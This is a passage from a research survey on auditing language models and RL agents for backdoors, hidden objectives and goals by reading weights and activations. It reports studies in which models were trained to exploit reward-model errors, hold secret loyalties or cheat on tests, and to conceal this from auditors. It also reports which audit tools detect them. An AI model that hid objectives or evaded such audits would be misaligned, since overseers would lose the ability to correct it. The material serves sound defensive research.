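### Reading a difference without running the model

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had more success without running any text through the model. A script projected the weight difference onto the vocabulary and listed the most affected tokens on one page. A language model then read the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was for. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A row on one of the pages showed that the update promotes "invalid" where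 the model is about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the rule, so its detections depended on those rows. But it never found a backdoor that changed a single character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, although it caught 41 of them from a simple test that ran the model on six example tasks. So an exactly low-rank difference is not always easier to read.

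When the brief said that the redirect was intended, the reader flagged only 1 of the 47. That was correct, because the same change can be an attack or a feature, and the redirect in the weights doesn't show whether the customer asked for it.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) uses a fine-tuned model to interpret its own weight changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known change. They then trained a single LoRA adapter so that adding it to any copy made that copy describe its change. They tested the adapter on copies that were not used to train it.

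In the first setting, each copy had a favourite topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only after a trigger like "Your SEP code is 432". The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100, asking "What topic were you trained on?" In the second setting, each copy had learned 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to produce the headline, which the stories never stated outright. This used 8,760 copies for training and 100 for testing. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

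| Adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well in its own setting but was nearly useless in the other. The topic adapter also worked with a new kind of trigger, an invisible character, and to some extent on copies whose weights had all changed. But when Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the trigger instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger is like working out a password from the program that checks it, whereas finding the behaviour only requires seeing what the program does once the password is correct.

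It isn't clear that DIT reads weights at all, and Goel and colleagues leave the question open. The adapter works inside the altered model while that model answers a question, so it may be detecting activations that the altered weights produce.

### Misalignment from one direction

In emergent misalignment, some models behave badly on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. In 2025, researchers showed that a single rank-one adapter can cause this, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses their setup but trains on risky financial advice. Such an adapter can change the model's activations along only one direction. That is too simple to contain a broad disposition to harm people, so most of the disposition must come from the rest of the model.

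*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Removing a small group of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing random directions left 27.5% of answers misaligned. Adding the same group of directions to the original model's activations made it broadly misaligned without any fine-tuning. The weight difference may therefore turn on something the model learned earlier, in which case subtracting the old weights removes most of what an auditor wants to understand.

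A single direction does not always reproduce the full effect of fine-tuning. The forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that an adapter in one layer was enough to misalign a 32-billion-parameter model. Adding a fixed direction taken from that adapter only partly reproduced the misalignment.

Adapters may also make misalignment look simpler than it is. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) compared adapters of rank 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around rank 50. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a rank-32 adapter made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not. When training can adjust only a few weights, it may be easier to make a model generally malicious than to teach it one narrow bad habit.

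### A small set of weights for harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for individual weights instead of directions. To estimate how much harder harmful answers would be to produce if a weight were zero, they multiplied the weight by the gradient of the loss on those answers. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.1. They then zeroed the weights that most supported harmful answers, except any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

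This changed only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even to prompts designed to get around their refusals, and kept most of their other abilities. Changing weights chosen using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The same method could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities, so it does not always find a compact set of weights.

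Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary. Keeping them and zeroing everything else leaves a model that can't write at all. Models with these weights pruned could still explain why a request was dangerous, and further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The researchers located part of an ability to comply with harmful requests, and a model can have that ability without having any harmful goal.

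They also found weights that contribute to emergent misalignment, using answers from models already fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. When they zeroed those weights before fine-tuning, the model learned the narrow behaviour with less broad misalignment. Zeroing the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect, so harmful answers and emergent misalignment seem to depend on different weights.

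### A blind audit

A hidden objective is harder to identify than a harmful ability because it may explain many behaviours that look unrelated. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an attempt to find one. Researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, make 52 errors, all of them invented. One supposed error was giving high scores to any recipe that contained chocolate. They trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors and never to admit why. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it was aiming for high scores rather than just repeating 47 learned habits.

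Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. That researcher's team used a sparse autoencoder to find features active on a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and these led to training documents about reward model errors. But an ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt worked just as well.

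The sparse autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the investigation started from an odd recipe. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette turned up only other recipes, but some of the features active as the model wrote the recipe were for reward model errors. Changing those features changed whether the model added chocolate. This is good evidence that the objective influenced the recipe, but it comes from activations and doesn't show which weights were responsible. Goel and colleagues point out that the rules of the game also denied teams access to the model from before fine-tuning, so no team could have used the weight difference.

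### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

One model and four teams are too few to rank auditing methods, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. The models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after KTO.

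An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It could always chat with the model. Some of the results, averaged over all the models, were:

| Extra tool | What the tool uses | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with generated prompts | Outputs | 53.2% |
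| Supplying the start of the answer, with generated prompts | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

In the three best tool sets, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chatting with the model. Five tool sets gave access to the model's internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoder features, early predictions decoded from a middle layer, and a separate model trained to describe activations. All five used activations rather than the difference in weights before and after fine-tuning.

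The internal tools helped mainly with the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and then taught to imitate evasive answers. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and they did slightly worse than chatting alone on models trained with KTO.

Part of the problem was that the agent didn't follow up on what the tools found. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same problem with tools that use only outputs. A better investigator might get more out of the internal tools. Even so, in the model that opposes AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised success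 from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while supplying the start of the answer with generated prompts raised it to 15.

### Using the weight difference on the same models

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* later tried the approach that AuditBench had left out. It truncates each matrix of the weight difference to its strongest direction, as in the flattery example, and then audits the resulting model. A forum post on the method, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, reports success rates of 85–98% for models trained on documents, but only 18–38% for those trained on conversations, which is close to the agent's rate without the method. Truncation may work by removing the training against confession, if that training lies mostly in the weaker directions. In models trained on conversations, the behaviour itself may be spread over more directions, so truncation would remove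 it too.

A method that uses only the predictions of the new model and a reference model did about as well as truncation, so the strong results on document-trained models are not evidence that auditors need the weights.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended DIT to more kinds of behaviour in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained one adapter on hundreds of altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including copies with backdoors, harmful roles and rare quirks. With it, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as with the best prompting tool in the original study. The adapter often reported behaviours that a model didn't have.

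Shenoy and colleagues then applied the adapter to a copy of the auditing-game model rebuilt on Llama. The model's answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. None of the answers stated the objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, but an auditor could use the revealed behaviours to guess it.

### Would this work on goals that nobody planted?

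These models are probably easier to audit than a model that acquired a goal in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, while a goal that emerges naturally may be more spread out. Also, most of their 14 behaviours are habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, and needn't involve a goal.

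Ordinary training changes many things at once. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. The difference between them was spread almost evenly over 62 of the 64 layers, and in each layer the ten strongest directions accounted for only 10–19% of that layer's difference. Keeping only one direction would discard most of such a difference, and the part that remains might not contain a goal.

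Some researchers have begun to test for behaviour that nobody planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes 3–25% of a model's weights towards a suspected behaviour. The behaviour becomes more prominent in models that already had it than in models that didn't. The paper applies this method to a Qwen model's tendency to claim that it has run code when it can't run any. The auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, and a positive result doesn't show where in the weights the behaviour comes from.

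Subtraction also requires an earlier version of the model without the goal. If the goal formed during the original training, the only such version is the random starting weights, and subtracting those leaves practically the whole model to interpret. Shenoy and colleagues tested a milder case by planting two behaviours in the starting model before they made the altered copies and trained the adapter. The behaviours were reported in 8% and 10% of answers produced with the adapter, compared with 22% and 26% when they were part of the later change.

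An outside auditor may have only the final weights, even when the developer has kept earlier ones. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their alarms with only the final weights on five backdoored models where using the weight difference had caught nearly every triggered response. The alarms caught all of the triggered responses in two models but only 7% in another, which is no better than chance.

An earlier version of a model helps only if the fine-tuned model was trained from it. Altaf found that one published version of the OLMo 2 1B model was unrelated to its supposed base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. The difference between the weights still had the concentrated shape of a normal fine-tuning update.

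## Has an agent's goal been found inside its network?

Goals that nobody planted are easier to study in small agents that play games. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Researchers choose the rewards, but the agent may end up pursuing something else, and in a simple game they can watch where it goes.

An experiment on such an agent could find three things. The first is a representation of where a target is, such as activations that mark the position of a piece of cheese. The second is a representation of how good outcomes are, such as a number that is higher for reaching the cheese than for reaching an empty corner. The third is the set of weights that determine which outcomes the agent pursues. Only finding the third would locate a standing goal in the weights. A representation of the cheese's position isn't a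 goal by itself, since a mouse that avoided cheese would need one too.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through mazes. Earlier researchers had trained it by rewarding it for reaching cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. This behaviour is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

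The mouse's choice can be partly predicted from distances in the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, as if seeing cheese nearby made the mouse more likely to go for it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which.

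A forum post with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, warns that these goals are not simply a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top-right region". The researchers had expected those two goals and at first dismissed mazes that didn't fit that expectation as exceptions.

To look for the goals inside the network, Mini and colleagues used the fact that it is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. Its activations form grids called channels, which roughly line up with the maze. They inspected the 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid, and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was.

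The researchers then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. It was much harder to send the mouse to some places, especially those far from the route to the top right. The researchers scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse takes each step of the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked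 better still, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position.

These experiments locate a representation of the target's position in the network's activations. Another test by the team suggests that the channels have more to do with perceiving cheese than with valuing it. The researchers took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it couldn't see any. If the difference represented how much the network favours cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, but doing so had no effect.

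A later forum post, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, comes closer to finding a representation of which target an agent is pursuing. The same channels were active for different targets, but at different overall levels, and adding one constant to the activations redirected the agent. This result is still about activations and doesn't identify which weights set the level.

### Plans for pushing boxes

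In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about work in progress, Garriga-Alonso (2023) suggested that a network trained on Sokoban might contain candidate plans and evaluations of them, and that probes could detect both.

The network was a DRC, a type that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It processes each position several times before it moves. It has no built-in planner or model of the game, but it solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move.

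Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained some probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and others to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. A probe given only the agent's 32 activations for one square in one layer did far better than a probe given the board itself. This comparison matters because a probe can sometimes predict these moves from the board alone, without using the agent's activations.

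To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
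| Agent's own route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, but the probe vectors clearly did better. Editing with the probe vectors changed the agent's plan, but the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the edits did not change its goal.

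Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on hard puzzles from a standard collection. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its next move as intended in 49% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted any success that didn't immediately get the box stuck. Probes for the next box or the next target had much less effect, at most about 15%. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

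A set of reflexes could also recover in this way, because the board would trigger the right moves again. But reflexes don't easily explain why a probe can predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, or why the predictions improve when the agent has more time. The agent even gives itself extra time by walking in circles early in a puzzle, although every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps first removed about 75% of these early circles. This is much better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than a mouse turning towards cheese.

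### The weights that build a plan

The plan is in the network's activations, but researchers can also interpret the weights that build it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of the plan. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

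Labelling the channels made it possible to interpret the kernels between them. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 5. The network first activates the "push right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, from which a push would move the box onto the target. One kernel spreads the activation forwards from square 1 to square 2, and another spreads it backwards from square 4 to square 3. Squares 1 to 4 are now all active, which is a complete plan. A wall at square 3 would produce a negative activation there, and the same kernels would spread it back along the path and cancel the plan. When two routes compete, other kernels suppress the direction with the weaker activation.

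Several edits support this account. When the researchers removed the kernels that make "down" and "right" compete, both routes stayed active. When they made the activation at a wall positive, the network planned a path straight through it. When they multiplied the kernels that extend plans by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks trained from different starting points. So researchers can find planning machinery in a network's weights, at least when there are only about 1.3 million of them, though they first had to label the channels by watching the agent play.

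It is less clear whether this machinery represents how good outcomes are. One of the network's outputs estimates future reward, but it is used for training and doesn't choose the moves. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and couldn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare several plans and pick the one with the highest value. In the 2025 study, they argue that the path activations work like values, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network follows the path with the stronger activations. They therefore say they have found a mesa-optimiser, an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

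These values differ from the rewards used in training. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, but the activations don't reflect the length of a route. The agent prefers short routes because they connect the box to the target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

In these examples, the activations rank routes that all lead to a target. The experiments don't show the network ranking that outcome against a different one. The weights that start a path at each target are the best candidates for determining what the agent pursues. But the edit to the kernels changed how far the agent can plan without changing what it plans for.

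### Transplanting weights in Craftax

The 2025 blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to change what an agent pursues. It calls Sokoban unsuitable for this and uses Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which a player has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps with rewards for a long list of achievements.

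The researchers first looked for goals in the activations by training linear probes to predict which of several useful intermediate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes that used only the game's description of the scene. In Craftax, what the agent can see and is carrying often makes the best next step obvious. The researchers also tried to steer the agent towards other goals by adding the probes' vectors to the activations, but this failed.

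They take this to mean that the agent doesn't explicitly represent its goals. The probe results alone don't show this, because if the scene determines the goal, both kinds of probe will do well whether or not the agent represents it. The failed steering is stronger evidence, but it covers only linear representations and one way of editing them. In Sokoban, by contrast, probes on activations beat probes on the board, and edits based on the activation probes changed the agent's behaviour.

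The second approach used weights:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the agent for 50 million more steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. They heavily penalised changes to the weights.
2. They ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied the most changed ones into the original agent.
3. They measured how much of the new reward this agent earned over 1,000 episodes.

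Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough to match the fine-tuned agent. The agent hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water, depending on where the copied weights came from. Of the experiments on these agents, this one comes closest to finding weights that determine which outcomes an agent pursues.

The penalty on changes encourages training to alter few weights, which makes the numbers less striking. They show how little has to change to redirect the agent, but the original goal could involve many more weights. The same problem arises in fact editing, where a small edit can override an answer without changing the weights that originally produced it.

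### A goal or a stronger reflex?

The transplanted weights may not contain a goal. Suppose an agent gives "attack" a score of 1 when a cow is close and "chop wood" a score of 2 when a tree is close. If both are close, it chops wood. Someone then changes one weight so that a nearby cow gives "attack" a score of 3. The agent will attack every cow it meets and earn far more reward for killing them. But it doesn't represent a dead cow as something to bring about, and the new weight has no effect when no cow is nearby.

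*Searching for Goals* favours an explanation of this kind. It concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that researchers can at least partly redirect, but no long-term reasoning that they could direct towards a new goal. For example, fine-tuning on coal may just strengthen the agent's existing coal-gathering habits. The study also found no shared goal weights that could be set to any target. Each goal seemed to have its own set of weights, and all of these goals were already useful in the original game. The researchers call their results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal-related information that could be used to control it.

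An increase in reward doesn't show whether an agent has a goal or a reflex, because either would produce it. A better test would put the only cow on the far side of a lake. An agent with the goal of killing cows might gather materials and build a bridge, while one with a stronger reflex would behave as before until a cow came near.

### A language model in a grid world

*Searching for Goals* suggests that large language models might be easier to redirect to arbitrary goals, since they may have learned about almost any goal from their training text. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it text grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The prompt specified the goal square, so the square's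 position had to be in the activations.

They trained a probe to predict what was on each square, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model started its written reasoning. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11 × 11 grids it scored 75.7%, while a linear probe scored 39.1%. The resulting map usually included the goal but also marked squares around it, and it often missed walls. The probe's top prediction for the goal was still less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

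Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves were the best available on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of them were, including 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They suggest that many mistakes come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. However, some moves could fit the decoded map by chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in a fairly open grid.

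The activations also contained parts of a plan. A decoder that had to predict all the upcoming moves at once got the first one right 41.5% of the time before the model's reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. It got the first five all right in 7.3% of cases before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is easy to beat here, because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares. After the reasoning, the activations were better for predicting the next few moves but worse for longer sequences.

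To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers paired grids that had the agent or the goal in a different place and had different best moves. They copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once always did, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer. The first is close to giving the model the other grid as input, and the second is close to copying the answer, so neither shows where the model treats the square as a goal.

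The model also responded to keys that had no use in its task. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When the key was on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. If so, this tendency comes from the weights rather than from the prompt. But it looks more like a response to a cue than a goal of collecting keys, and the researchers didn't trace it to particular weights.

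## Do networks with the same goal share anything in their weights?

Researchers have mostly studied game-playing agents one at a time. An auditor would like to learn what a goal looks like in some networks and then recognise it in others, but this works only if networks with the same goal have something in common. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that they need not. Their argument rests on multiple realizability, the possibility that quite different internal arrangements carry out the same goal:

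1. Two systems that seek cheese may behave alike but work in radically different ways, and even one system may contain several algorithms for finding cheese.
2. A goal therefore leaves no unique trace in a network's activations or weights.
3. A probe can learn to detect a goal only if there is such a trace.
4. Probes for goals will therefore fail.

It is hard to dispute that different mechanisms can serve the same goal. But it doesn't follow that these mechanisms have no detectable property in common. The numbers 35, 84 and 91 share no digits, for example, but all are multiples of 7, which anyone can check by dividing. (Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal depends partly on an agent's surroundings, which is a separate dispute.)

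### Can behaviour settle what the goal is?

We could instead define goals by behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. They measure how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it optimises a given utility function, which scores outcomes.

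Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on one side. If it always turns towards the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese lets us predict its choice perfectly, a gain of 1 bit over guessing. If it turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, the gain is about 0.28 bits. If it turns at random, the gain is zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a maze without cheese, or one where every path ends in a black hole, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. This barely weakens the measure, because the assumption then predicts nothing and every mouse scores zero. Their objection about computation is stronger. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one turns away, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff, and the computation needed to solve models of such situations grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

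Their main objection is about how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player who is trying to win may also be trying to win by a certain margin, or in under an hour. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and would it still want cheese it could only eat tomorrow? Adding a condition to a goal gives a slightly different goal. An experimenter can distinguish any two such goals, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, but can't run every such test.

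This objection applies equally to claims based on weights. It limits how precise a claim about a goal can be, but a rough claim can still be true. For example, it can be true that a mouse is crossing a maze to get cheese and not to find the exit, even if nobody knows which kinds of cheese it would eat.

### Classifying networks by their training

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a definition that is easier to compute. Under it, an agent is goal-directed if it does nearly as well as possible on many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations, such as reaching one particular square. A reward that varies a little from square to square is dense.

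According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera apply this idea to a network's internals. They train a classifier to distinguish the activations of models trained for sparse objectives from those of models trained for dense ones, and treat sparsity as the sign of goal-directedness. The forum post *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* explains a related method using Bayes' theorem. Researchers generate equal numbers of policies (rules for choosing actions) in two ways and train a classifier to tell which way produced each one. If a policy is four times as likely to be produced the first way as the second, an ideal classifier gives an 80% probability that it was produced the first way.

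According to the post, the classifier may instead learn quirks of training unrelated to goals. Even with a perfect classifier of this kind, an auditor would learn only that a network resembles goal-directed ones, not what its goal is.

### A thousand linear networks

To test their argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. A straight boundary could separate the clusters in each task, which guaranteed that training would succeed. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful test, both kinds of classifier did no better than chance.

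They conclude that networks don't directly encode goals. They accept that the classifiers' limitations could explain the result, but find this less convincing because both kinds of classifier failed.

The paper doesn't give the depth or width of the networks, and depth matters a lot. A linear network with a single layer has one weight for each input, and these weights directly describe the boundary. If the clusters are side by side in the first task and one above the other in the second, the larger weight will usually be on the horizontal coordinate in the first task and on the vertical one in the second. Even a linear classifier should detect that difference. If it didn't, that would suggest that the networks had more layers, that the two tasks needed similar boundaries, or that training stopped while the weights still mostly reflected their random starting values.

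The same classifier can fail on two-layer networks even when the tasks are completely different. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. The weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) all compute 6*x*. A network trained on the opposite task, −6*x*, might have the weights (2, −3) or (−2, 3).

| Weights | What the network computes | Product of the weights |
|---|---|---|
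| (2, 3) | 6*x* | 6 |
| (−2, −3) | 6*x* | 6 |
| (2, −3) | −6*x* | −6 |
| (−2, 3) | −6*x* | −6 |

These four points are the corners of a rectangle, with networks for the same task at opposite corners. So no straight line can separate the two tasks, but multiplying the two weights is enough to tell them apart.

A non-linear classifier could in principle learn to multiply the right weights, but this gets much harder in larger networks. A network with two inputs, 64 hidden units and one output has 192 weights (ignoring thresholds). What it computes depends on just two numbers, each of which is a sum of 64 products of weights. A classifier without this structure built in has to find the 128 relevant products among 18,528 possible ones, with at most 1,000 networks to learn from. A researcher who knows how the layers connect can get both numbers with one matrix multiplication.

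The experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't find a task's trace in the raw weights. The trace can still exist, because two linear networks that classify some points differently must have weights that multiply out to different results.

Sometimes, however, it is impossible to tell from a network's weights which task it was trained on. Suppose one task has clusters around (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the other has clusters around (0, 2) and (0, −2). A network that adds the two coordinates and checks whether the result is positive can solve both tasks. Training on either task could produce this same network, with the same behavior.

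The word "goal" also fits these tasks poorly, because a network that sorts points into two groups isn't trying to bring anything about. The word fits a Sokoban agent much better, since the agent forms a new plan when researchers interfere with its old one.

### Undoing the symmetries

A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with all their connections, is one example. A layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, all of which compute the same thing. With ReLU neurons, multiplying a neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 also leaves the network's output unchanged. A classifier that treats the raw weights as an ordinary list of numbers has to learn that all these versions are equivalent.

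Researchers can instead build classifiers that ignore the order of the neurons. In 2023, Navon and colleagues tested one on small networks that each stored a picture of a handwritten digit. It recognised the digit from the weights far more accurately than an ordinary classifier did. This is good evidence that having many equivalent arrangements doesn't by itself make weights unreadable, although recognising a stored picture is much easier than recognising a goal.

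Comparing networks trained from the same starting point largely avoids the problem, because a given neuron usually has a similar role in all of them. The 2025 and 2026 methods that identify hidden behaviours from weight differences benefit from this. However, a method such as Diff Interpretation Tuning may still detect only the kinds of change it was trained on.

Researchers can compare networks with different starting points by using something outside the networks, as when they matched the layers of two BERT copies through the vocabulary. The weights of the separately trained Sokoban networks also contain similar kernels for extending plans, but researchers found this similarity only after they had worked out what the channels represented.

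### Two ways to add on a clock

Undoing symmetries doesn't help if the networks solve the problem in different ways. A good example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, partly by reading its weights. The network represents the numbers as points on circles and in effect adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, where 2 is.

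Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (no relation to the backdoor study) found networks that use another method. These networks in effect take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and double its angle. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is at 210°, and doubling this also gives 420°. The difference between the methods is clearest when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock:

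| Sum | Angles added | Midpoint | Midpoint's angle doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 60° | on the rim, at 30° | 60° |
| 9 + 5 | 420° = 60° | halfway to the rim, at 210° | 420° = 60° |
| 10 + 4 | 420° = 60° | at the centre | no angle to double |

Real networks deal with this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

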